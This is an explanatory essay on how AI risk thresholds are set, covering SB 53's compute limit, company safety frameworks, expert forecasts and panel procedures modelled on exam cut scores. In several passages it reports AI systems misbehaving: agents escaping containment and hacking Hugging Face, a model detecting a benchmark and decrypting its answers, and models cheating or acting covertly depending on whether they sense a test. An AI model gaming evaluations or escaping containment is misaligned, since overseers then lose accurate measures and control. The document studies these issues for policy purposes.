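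### Anthropic's figures for its own models

In December 2026, Anthropic said that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute it uses to train its models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had just published an article on how to measure AI progress, and co-founder Sam McCandlish discussed the policy consequences. McCandlish said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some had used far fewer operations than that.

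In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the company's figure also includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. SB 53 counts those stages too, so if the figure had left them out, some of the models might still have been over the legal threshold.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, replied to backslashN with a revised guess about Claude Opus 4.x, one of the company's model families. Nesov had believed it was trained with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thought the figure might be about a quarter of that. Under the formula for training compute, two modest changes in the assumptions can make a difference this large.

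| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Operations (6 × N × D) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.73 × 10²⁶ |

Both sets of assumptions are attempts to fit what outsiders can observe, including what the company charges for the model. Under the first set, the model is three times over the threshold in SB 53, and under the second it is below the threshold. Nesov changed the assumptions to agree with Anthropic's statement, so the new estimate doesn't independently confirm that statement.

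Errors of this size can make a count of models almost useless when many models are close to the threshold, but may not change the count when the threshold is far from them. Suppose, in an invented example, that outsiders estimate ten models used 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 5 and 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Eight of these estimates are above 10²⁶. If every estimate is four times the true figure, only the last two models are actually above it. A threshold of 10²⁵ would catch all ten whether or not the estimates were right, because even the smallest model would have used 1.25 × 10²⁵. Pass rates are similarly sensitive to small errors when the pass mark is set where scores bunch together.

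The word "most" in Anthropic's statement leaves room for some models above 10²⁶, and Nesov thinks the company's largest, Mythos and Fable, may be among them. The statement also covers only one developer. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but doesn't have their figures, so the statement doesn't justify dividing every outside estimate by four.

Efficiency gains create a further problem for a fixed threshold. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since then do the same work with a third of the compute. An equally capable model would now need only 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold. One more small improvement would bring it under, although its capabilities, and presumably its risks, would be unchanged. These figures are guesses, but the example shows why the number of models above the threshold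 can become a poor measure of how many dangerous models exist.

McCandlish similarly said, according to IT之家, that a rule based only on 10²⁶ could miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. From June 2026 it recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, which McCandlish said might affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

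When the company made that recommendation, it knew how many Claude models fell between the two thresholds. California's lawmakers did not have that number when they adopted 10²⁶, and the public did not get even a rough figure until December. The lawmakers were in the position of a testing agency that has to guess scores the candidates already know.

McCandlish also said that relying on the compute threshold had left an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked the company, and that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state may have meant something other than compute, because SB 53 also limits which incidents developers must report, in several cases to those that cause death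 or injury. A lower compute threshold would have covered the incident if the problem was that the model was too small, but if the problem was that nobody was hurt badly enough, California would have to change the definition of an incident.

California officials have since proposed rules that depend less on a single number. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to order dangerous models shut down. From testing, the state could learn things about a model's capabilities that it cannot learn from a count of operations.

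### Thresholds that companies set for their own models

AI companies that write their own thresholds know more about their models than any legislator does. Several have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that helps people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company writing such a threshold has usually tested its existing models on related tasks, and may be testing an unreleased one.

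The dates of some revisions show which models were close at the time.

| Company and date | Change | Nearby release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 31, 2025 | Split its threshold for AI research in two and added a second one for weapons | Claude Opus 4, 52 days later |
| OpenAI, April 15, 2025 | Cut four risk levels to two and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework | o3 and o4-mini, one day later |
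| Google DeepMind, September 22, 2025 | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 52 days earlier |
| Anthropic, February 24, 2026 | Separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do | Claude Opus 4.6, 19 days earlier |

Timing alone is weak evidence about motive because these companies release models often. If a company releases a model every 60 days, a framework revision on a random day will be 15 days from the nearest release on average. A one-day gap is less likely to be chance, but the company may prefer to publish a new framework with the first model it applies to.

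There is better evidence of what OpenAI knew. In its February 2025 report on deep research, a tool for long online investigations, OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have put them at its "High" level. So when OpenAI published its new framework in April, it knew that its models were close to one of the thresholds.

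The new version still placed a model at High if it gave novices meaningful help in making known threats, and it specified that the comparison was with tools available in 2021. The fixed date stops the standard from drifting. Without it, a company could say that each new model adds little to what the previous one offered, and a series of small steps could produce a very capable model that was never rated High. California's early-exit examination used a fixed sample of pupils for much the same reason.

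OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its other rules, including those on how people may use its products. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. His main complaint was about testing. The new version no longer required tests of some specially trained variants of a model, and OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. Reducing testing can loosen a threshold even if its wording stays the same, because a model that nobody has tested in its most capable form is less likely to be found to cross it. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology.

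Anthropic had a similar experience with its first model near a threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3, although it had not determined that the model had passed the threshold for weapons. It said it had been able to rule this out for earlier models but could not for this one. The written threshold stayed in place, but the company couldn't measure which side of it the model was on.

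The same difficulty appeared with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One threshold was the ability to fully do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic reported that the model did so well on most of the automated tests that the company could no longer use them to show it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff, in which none of the 16 participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. These employees were judging a model their company wanted to release, and they were judging it against an existing threshold, which is closer to marking an examinee than to setting a pass mark.

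Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but argued that the process was breaking down and might reach the wrong decision on Opus 5. Anthropic revised its framework later that month. It said that fixed capability levels had proved more ambiguous than expected, and that models had come close to some of them without clearly crossing. *Time* described the revision as dropping the company's main safety pledge, because Anthropic no longer promised to stop on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company's explanation and its critics' complaint can both be accurate, since a threshold may be both hard to measure and burdensome to keep.

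AI companies have started to discuss setting thresholds while knowing the exact figures for existing models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models' behavior. Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses over time, and Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

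With those curves, anyone proposing a limit can see which of the two companies' models are already past it and roughly when the next ones will be. Compute estimates have never shown this. But loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan lists this among the measure's basic features and considers loss an excellent research tool, but one with drawbacks as a basis for limits. Two models with the same loss could differ in how much they help someone planning an attack.

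### Experts who thought the models were years away

Experts outside the companies have sometimes judged a threshold without knowing that a model was about to reach it. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 experienced forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the current risk at 0.3 percent a year.

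The Institute then asked how that figure would change if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 percent a year. At these rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years would be 3 percent without those capabilities and 14 percent with them. The median fell to 0.4 percent a year when the experts also assumed controls on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

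Most of them expected models to first match the virologists between 2030 and 2034. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that helped with the study, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the Institute published the study in July.

The experts were therefore wrong by at least five years on the checkable part of the question. Panelists in testing make a similar mistake when they misjudge how hard a question is for borderline examinees, and results from real examinees can correct it. The estimate of 1.5 percent can't be corrected this way, because nobody can look up the right answer. The Institute collected it as a forecast about a hypothetical scenario, and the experts might have given a higher or lower number if they had known the scenario was already real. The study had no second round in which they learned o3's result and forecast the risk again,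 so we can't tell whether or how their estimate would have changed.

It also did not set a threshold. A government could use the forecasts to argue that safeguards should begin when a model matches top virologists, but it would first have to decide whether the increase in risk that experts estimated, from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, justifies the cost.

Better reports would at least let outsiders see what a company had decided before it tested a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Under this standard, developers would state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. They would also report what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, whether they registered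 those conditions in advance, and whether anyone significantly disagreed about what the results meant.

A cut score recorded before a panel sees the failure rate has a similar use. If a company says before testing that a score of 60 percent would rule in a capability, and the model then scores 65, readers will notice if the company raises the threshold to 70. If the company first names a threshold after the tests, readers can't tell whether the result influenced the choice. Registering a threshold before testing doesn't hide earlier models' results from the company, so it can still choose one that it expects the next model to stay below.

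McCaslin and colleagues include sample passages to show developers what a good report looks like. One describes a panel of experts that judges in three rounds, a procedure similar to those used for school and licensing examinations. The passage does not report on a real panel, so it provides no evidence about how experts would change an AI threshold after learning which models were above it.

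## Should people setting AI thresholds see which existing models would cross the line?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which one group set an AI threshold knowing which models would cross it and another group set one without knowing. Any answer therefore has to rest largely on analogy with school and licensing tests, where researchers have observed how panels react to examinees' results. The analogy is probably sound for predicting that experts will misjudge what models can do, but it is weaker for predicting how they will react to a short list of commercial products whose makers they may know.

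### Six models and three possible lines

Suppose a government asks a panel to set a threshold score on a test of biological laboratory skills. Developers would have to add safeguards to any AI model that scores at or above it. Six models exist, with scores of 41, 48, 55, 62, 66 and 71 out of 100. A threshold of 60 would cover three of them, 65 would cover two, and 72 would cover none.

These counts look more certain than they are. If scores have a standard error of 4 points, the model at 62 is only half a standard error above a line at 60. Assuming normally distributed errors and no other information about the model, there is about a 69 percent chance that its true level is above 60. The table repeats this calculation for all six models and shows what their successors would score if each did 10 points better.

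| Score | Chance of truly being above 60 | Chance of truly being above 72 | Successor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 51 |
| 48 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 58 |
| 55 | 11% | under 0.1% | 65 |
| 62 | 69% | 0.6% | 72 |
| 66 | 93% | 7% | 76 |
| 71 | 99.7% | 40% | 81 |

No model's measured score is above a line at 72, but there is a 40 percent chance that the best model's true score is. If the errors are independent, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one of the six models has a true score above the line.

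What to do about a doubtful model depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as it did with the surgeons. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies that reasoning to AI by comparing the harm from releasing an unsafe model with the harm from an unnecessary delay. If releasing an unsafe model is ten times as bad, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 11, or 9 percent. Suppose the danger begins at a true level of 60. The model that scored 55 has an 11 percent chance of being above that level, so its developer would have to add safeguards too. In practice the duty would begin at a score of about 55, and the panel has to be clear about whether it is choosing the true level of 60 or the score of 55.

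The counts also go out of date quickly. Four of the successors would cross a line at 60, and three would cross a line at 72. A panel that chose 72 to avoid burdening anyone would only delay the burden by one generation of models.

### What a panel could learn from the list

Every threshold implies a judgment about existing models, whether or not the people choosing it look at them. A panel that picks 72 without seeing the list, for example, has cleared all six models without knowing it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) discuss the two main compute thresholds of the time. They argue that a regulator should choose 10²⁵ operations because it has concluded that models like GPT-4 need regulating, and 10²⁶ because it believes that no current model has worrying capabilities.

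The list can also reveal a mistake, just as a 95 percent failure rate among safe doctors would. If the line is at 60 and independent testers have found that the model that scored 66 gives novices no useful help, the line may be too low. If they have watched the model that scored 48 guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, the line may be too high.

If both findings are true, the problem is the test, and moving the line can't fix it. Any line low enough to catch the dangerous model, which scored 48, also catches the harmless one, which scored 66. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of a similar problem with general benchmarks, where some AI systems may score poorly overall but still be dangerous in particular areas.

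To use the list this way, a panel needs evidence about the models that doesn't come from the test itself. The doctors had years of safe practice behind them, but comparable evidence about AI models is scarce. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) describes a "grey zone" where the evidence shows neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. Karnofsky, who led the redesign of Anthropic's safety policy and writes in a personal capacity, gives the company's weapons threshold as an example. More than nine months after Anthropic adopted its stricter safeguards as a precaution, and even after a randomized trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In such cases, a panel could easily call a model harmless when nobody knows whether it is.

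The best reason to show the list may be that experts misjudge current models, and not always in the same direction. Biology experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to match top virologists on a troubleshooting test years later than it did. In a later study, forecasters expected too much of AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial with 153 laboratory novices. The novices had eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use mid-2025 language models.

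| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of the share who would finish all three tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast among virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual share | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual figures correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit from the models. But the virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they knew the laboratory work best.

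Three months later, in something close to a standard-setting panel's second round, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result and seeing one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Parry and colleagues also found that the range of estimates narrowed notably. As with the Korean physicians, we can't tell how much of this came from the results and how much from seeing what others thought, and the forecasters were estimating a risk, not setting a threshold. Still, the study shows that experts on AI risk revise their judgments after this kind of feedback, though most do so modestly or not at all.

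Together, the two studies suggest that a list of test scores could mislead a panel. A panelist who knew only that a model had beaten virologists on a troubleshooting test might want a much lower line, while one who saw only the laboratory trial might want a higher one. The list should therefore include both kinds of evidence where they exist. It should also show how fast scores are rising. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, models reached some of the capabilities in the months after the survey. The experts' mistake was partly about the pace of progress, so a list of the models available at the time might not have corrected it.

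Panelists may also need the list to estimate how much work a line will create for regulators. If a regulator has enough skilled staff to examine two models properly, a line that catches four may produce four superficial reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes the related point that a threshold should increase demand for rigorous audits without encouraging auditors to "churn out" poor ones. Limited staff is a policy reason for moving a line, but it isn't evidence that the models are safe. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator might raise a compute threshold because cheaper computing has brought too many developers above it, but add that society would then be accepting more risk.

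### How the list can move a line that was in the right place

A panel that sees that the highest of six models' scores is 71 may be tempted to set the threshold at 72. No existing model would cross it, so no company would object or have to change a product, and the panel can tell itself that the threshold is meant for future models. That would be a good choice if the danger really begins at 72, but if it begins at 60, the panel has based the threshold on this year's products instead of on biology.

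The damage grows if later panels do the same. When the next models reach a top score of 81, a panel that again wants to catch no existing model will choose 82, and the panel after that will choose 92. Each change looks small compared with the models of the day. McCaslin and colleagues warn of such a "ratcheting" effect when developers judge a model by comparing it with other models, because a worrying absolute level of capability can go unnoticed as the comparison models improve. They regard human experts' performance as a steadier reference point. In the example, a panel could use a trained laboratory technician's score on the test, which wouldn't change when a new model came out.

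A panel can also start from the harm a model could do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using a level of acceptable risk to help set capability thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests that a good "tripwire" capability should be connected to a plausible account of how a model with that capability could harm society. Neither starting point depends on which models exist, so a panel that used one would have a reason for its threshold before seeing which models would cross it.

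Conflicts of interest make it more worrying that a list of the models over the line could sway panellists. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey. The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest, at −1.43. Experts favoured mixed panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08), so a panel might include employees of the companies on the list.

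Where people work seems to affect what they want from a threshold. Private-sector participants tended to disagree that compute thresholds should identify models for further scrutiny, averaging −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79. The private-sector participants may have had good technical reasons, and many of them did not work for AI developers. But a panel drawn mostly from the private sector would probably set a different threshold from one drawn mostly from other sectors, whether or not the panels saw which existing models would cross it.

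Karnofsky describes the same pressure from inside a company. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain lines could have forced the company to pause development unilaterally. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. He was describing how staff judge a model against an existing line, but people choosing a new line would have the same reason to place it beyond the models' capabilities.

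Hiding the list would not remove this pressure. A panelist who works for a developer already knows how that company's models score and may know about an unreleased one. If the organisers withhold the list, the panelists with the most money at stake will know more than the others.

### Where the analogy with examinees fails

The panelists didn't know the 28 people who failed at a cut score of 24 in the invented 40-question test, but they can identify the six models and their owners. A line anywhere from 63 to 66 places the duty on the same two models, while a line at 67 exempts the developer of the model at 66. A panelist who proposes 67 therefore benefits that company, whether or not she means to. Teachers and doctors on testing panels have loyalties too, but few of them could tell which of their own pupils or trainees would benefit from a one-point change.

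One advantage of having only six models is that a panel could spend a day on each, talking to the people who tested it and reading examples of its answers. A licensing board can't do this for every candidate who falls just below a pass mark. Percentages would be nearly useless here, because each model is 17 percent of the group, so the panel should look at the individual cases.

A candidate for a medical licence also wants to score above the line, while a developer who wants to avoid extra duties would rather score below it. Studying usually makes the candidate a better doctor, but a developer can lower its model's score by testing it half-heartedly. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, experts strongly agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44) and that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law (1.20), the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it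 becomes a target. A testing panel can usually assume that examinees did their best, but an AI panel can't assume that the six scores show the models' best performance unless it knows who ran the tests and how hard they tried.

Rapid turnover also makes it hard for an AI regulator to keep a standard steady by repeating old questions, as MRCP(UK) does. Those questions may end up in new models' training data, and the models can then answer from memory. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises developing new questions or fundamentally changing old ones. But if every generation of models faces different questions, a rise from 62 to 72 may partly reflect an easier test.

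A model may also recognise that someone is testing it, which can make its score too high or too low. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified a web-research test and decrypted the answers. If the model at 66 had done this and its real level was 56, only two models should have crossed a line at 60, instead of three. The standard error of 4 points doesn't account for this kind of error because it covers only chance variation.

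Most of the other recent evidence concerns how safely models behave in tests, not what they can do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behavior, and adding such reasoning reduced it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite pattern, with all six models studied doing worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in production. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false.

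The effect may also differ between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that invited cheating, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from one task, and the author calls it tentative. If it holds more widely, staff can't correct all the scores on a list by the same amount, and a comparison between generations may partly measure how well each model recognises a test. The list should include what testers did to check for this, and panelists should give less weight to unchecked scores.

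### Agreeing on a line before a test and revising it later

Disputes about a threshold are hardest to settle once everyone knows the result. Gekker and colleagues, who build AI evaluations at Pattern Labs, want thresholds settled "during the design phase, not debated during evaluation". They would first identify the decision the test is meant to inform, then the threats, then the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and only then set the level at which a capability becomes dangerous.

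Their running example is programmers who work at power plants or other critical infrastructure and might attack it from the inside. They set the threshold at an AI system whose code can spread through the internal network and cause damage in 10 percent of attempts. They think a good threshold is reasonably convenient to measure, corresponds closely to the threat, and lets experts agree from the results whether a model has crossed it. The line at 60 might not meet the last requirement, since experts could argue about whether the model at 62 has crossed it. Gekker and colleagues would want the panel to decide in advance how to treat a score that close.

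The paper gives practitioners' advice but does not test it in an experiment. It also leaves open whether people should see existing models' scores at the design stage. Among other methods, it suggests setting a threshold by comparing a model with what attackers can already do, which may require knowing what existing models offer them. So a panel could follow Gekker and colleagues' advice and still look at the list, as long as it set the threshold before anyone tested the next model.

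Other authors worry more about thresholds that stay fixed too long. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to change a threshold's value over time and, if needed, replace the metric. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls for regular updates to thresholds as technology develops. Heim and Koessler suggest checking at least every couple of months whether a compute threshold needs changing. Schuett and colleagues' experts also supported periodic updates (1.47). Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment can become harmful when circumstances change, and that people should judge each revision on its merits.

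A policy can also postpone setting a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that lists some capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but sets no thresholds for them until the developer has assessed the risks further. Waiting avoids a bad guess, but whoever eventually sets the threshold may know exactly which product will cross it.

The forum post *retroactive if then commitments* proposes the opposite remedy, asking people to imagine the lines they would have drawn in 2020, before models came near them, and to honour those lines now. This is attractive because people in 2020 had no current product to protect. But they also knew much less about how AI would develop, and today's readers can't reconstruct their choice without being influenced by what has happened since. A line that someone wrote down at the time would be better evidence.

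A regulator can satisfy both camps by keeping the line fixed while it assesses a model and reconsidering the line on a published date, or sooner if someone finds strong new evidence. Moving the line from 60 to 65 in the week that a model scores 62 would look like a favour to its developer, but the same change would be easier to defend if it were made at a scheduled review for a reason that applies to all models.

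### Four ways to run the panel

A panel might never see the list of models that would cross the threshold. This procedure is the simplest to organise and gives existing models the least influence over the threshold. But experience in testing counts against it, because panels that work only from the questions, like Schoon and colleagues' committees, sometimes choose levels that they would not defend if they saw the consequences. The main harm comes later, if a legislature has to correct a badly set threshold after companies have planned around it. It is also impossible to keep a panel completely ignorant, since experts read about the leading models and each would bring her own, possibly outdated, list.

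The panel could instead see the list from the start, which takes little extra time and gives everyone the same facts. ACT's two small trials found no consistent effect of showing impact data early, so we can't tell from them whether an early list would fix an AI panel's attention on 72. The risk seems greater for an AI panel because the list is short and its top score is easy to remember. If the panel chose 72, nobody could tell what it would have chosen without the list.

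Staff could remove the models' names, which would make it harder to favour a particular company. No testing study closely matches this case, because impact data never name the examinees. In the experiments with false data, panelists followed wrong figures about as readily as right ones, which suggests that the scores would still influence an AI panel without the names. Panelists could also identify the models. Even if staff showed only how many models each line would catch, the count would drop just above 62, 66 and 71, so panelists could work out the scores and match them to published rankings. Removing the names would also take away much of the list's value as evidence, because the panel could not ask whether a particular model had proved harmless or dangerous.

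Under the remaining procedure, the panel records a line before seeing the list. It then sees the list with names and may change the line only if it gives a written reason. This adapts the two sets of cut scores that ACT's advisers proposed for NAEP, and adds the requirement for written reasons.

In the example, the panel might first set the line at 65, based on descriptions of what a dangerous model could do. The panel then sees from the list that the model at 62 is below the line, although independent testers had watched it help novices through a step the panel had called dangerous. The panel lowers the line to 61 and writes down why. The regulator can review only two models this year, so it moves the line back to 65 and says the reason is staffing.

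With the full record, the next panel would know that the evidence supported 61, whereas someone who saw only the first and last numbers would think nothing had happened. The panel could also see that the staffing decision had avoided one review for one year, because four of the successors would cross the line whether it was set at 61 or 65.

This procedure needs another round of voting, time to discuss each model, and someone independent to check the scores and the reasons. Panelists may be reluctant to change a line they have already recorded, a problem the Center for Assessment warns about when data arrive late. Others may want to spare a company and present the change as a technical correction. No experiment in the testing field shows that written reasons improve cut scores. The record can also be politically awkward, because critics will quote the stricter number whenever the final line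 is looser.

Even so, it is probably the best of the four for an AI threshold. It lets panelists correct mistakes about what models can do, and it lets outsiders see when the list has changed where panelists set the threshold. The developers' employees could answer the panel's questions but should not vote. The panel should finish before the next model's results arrive.
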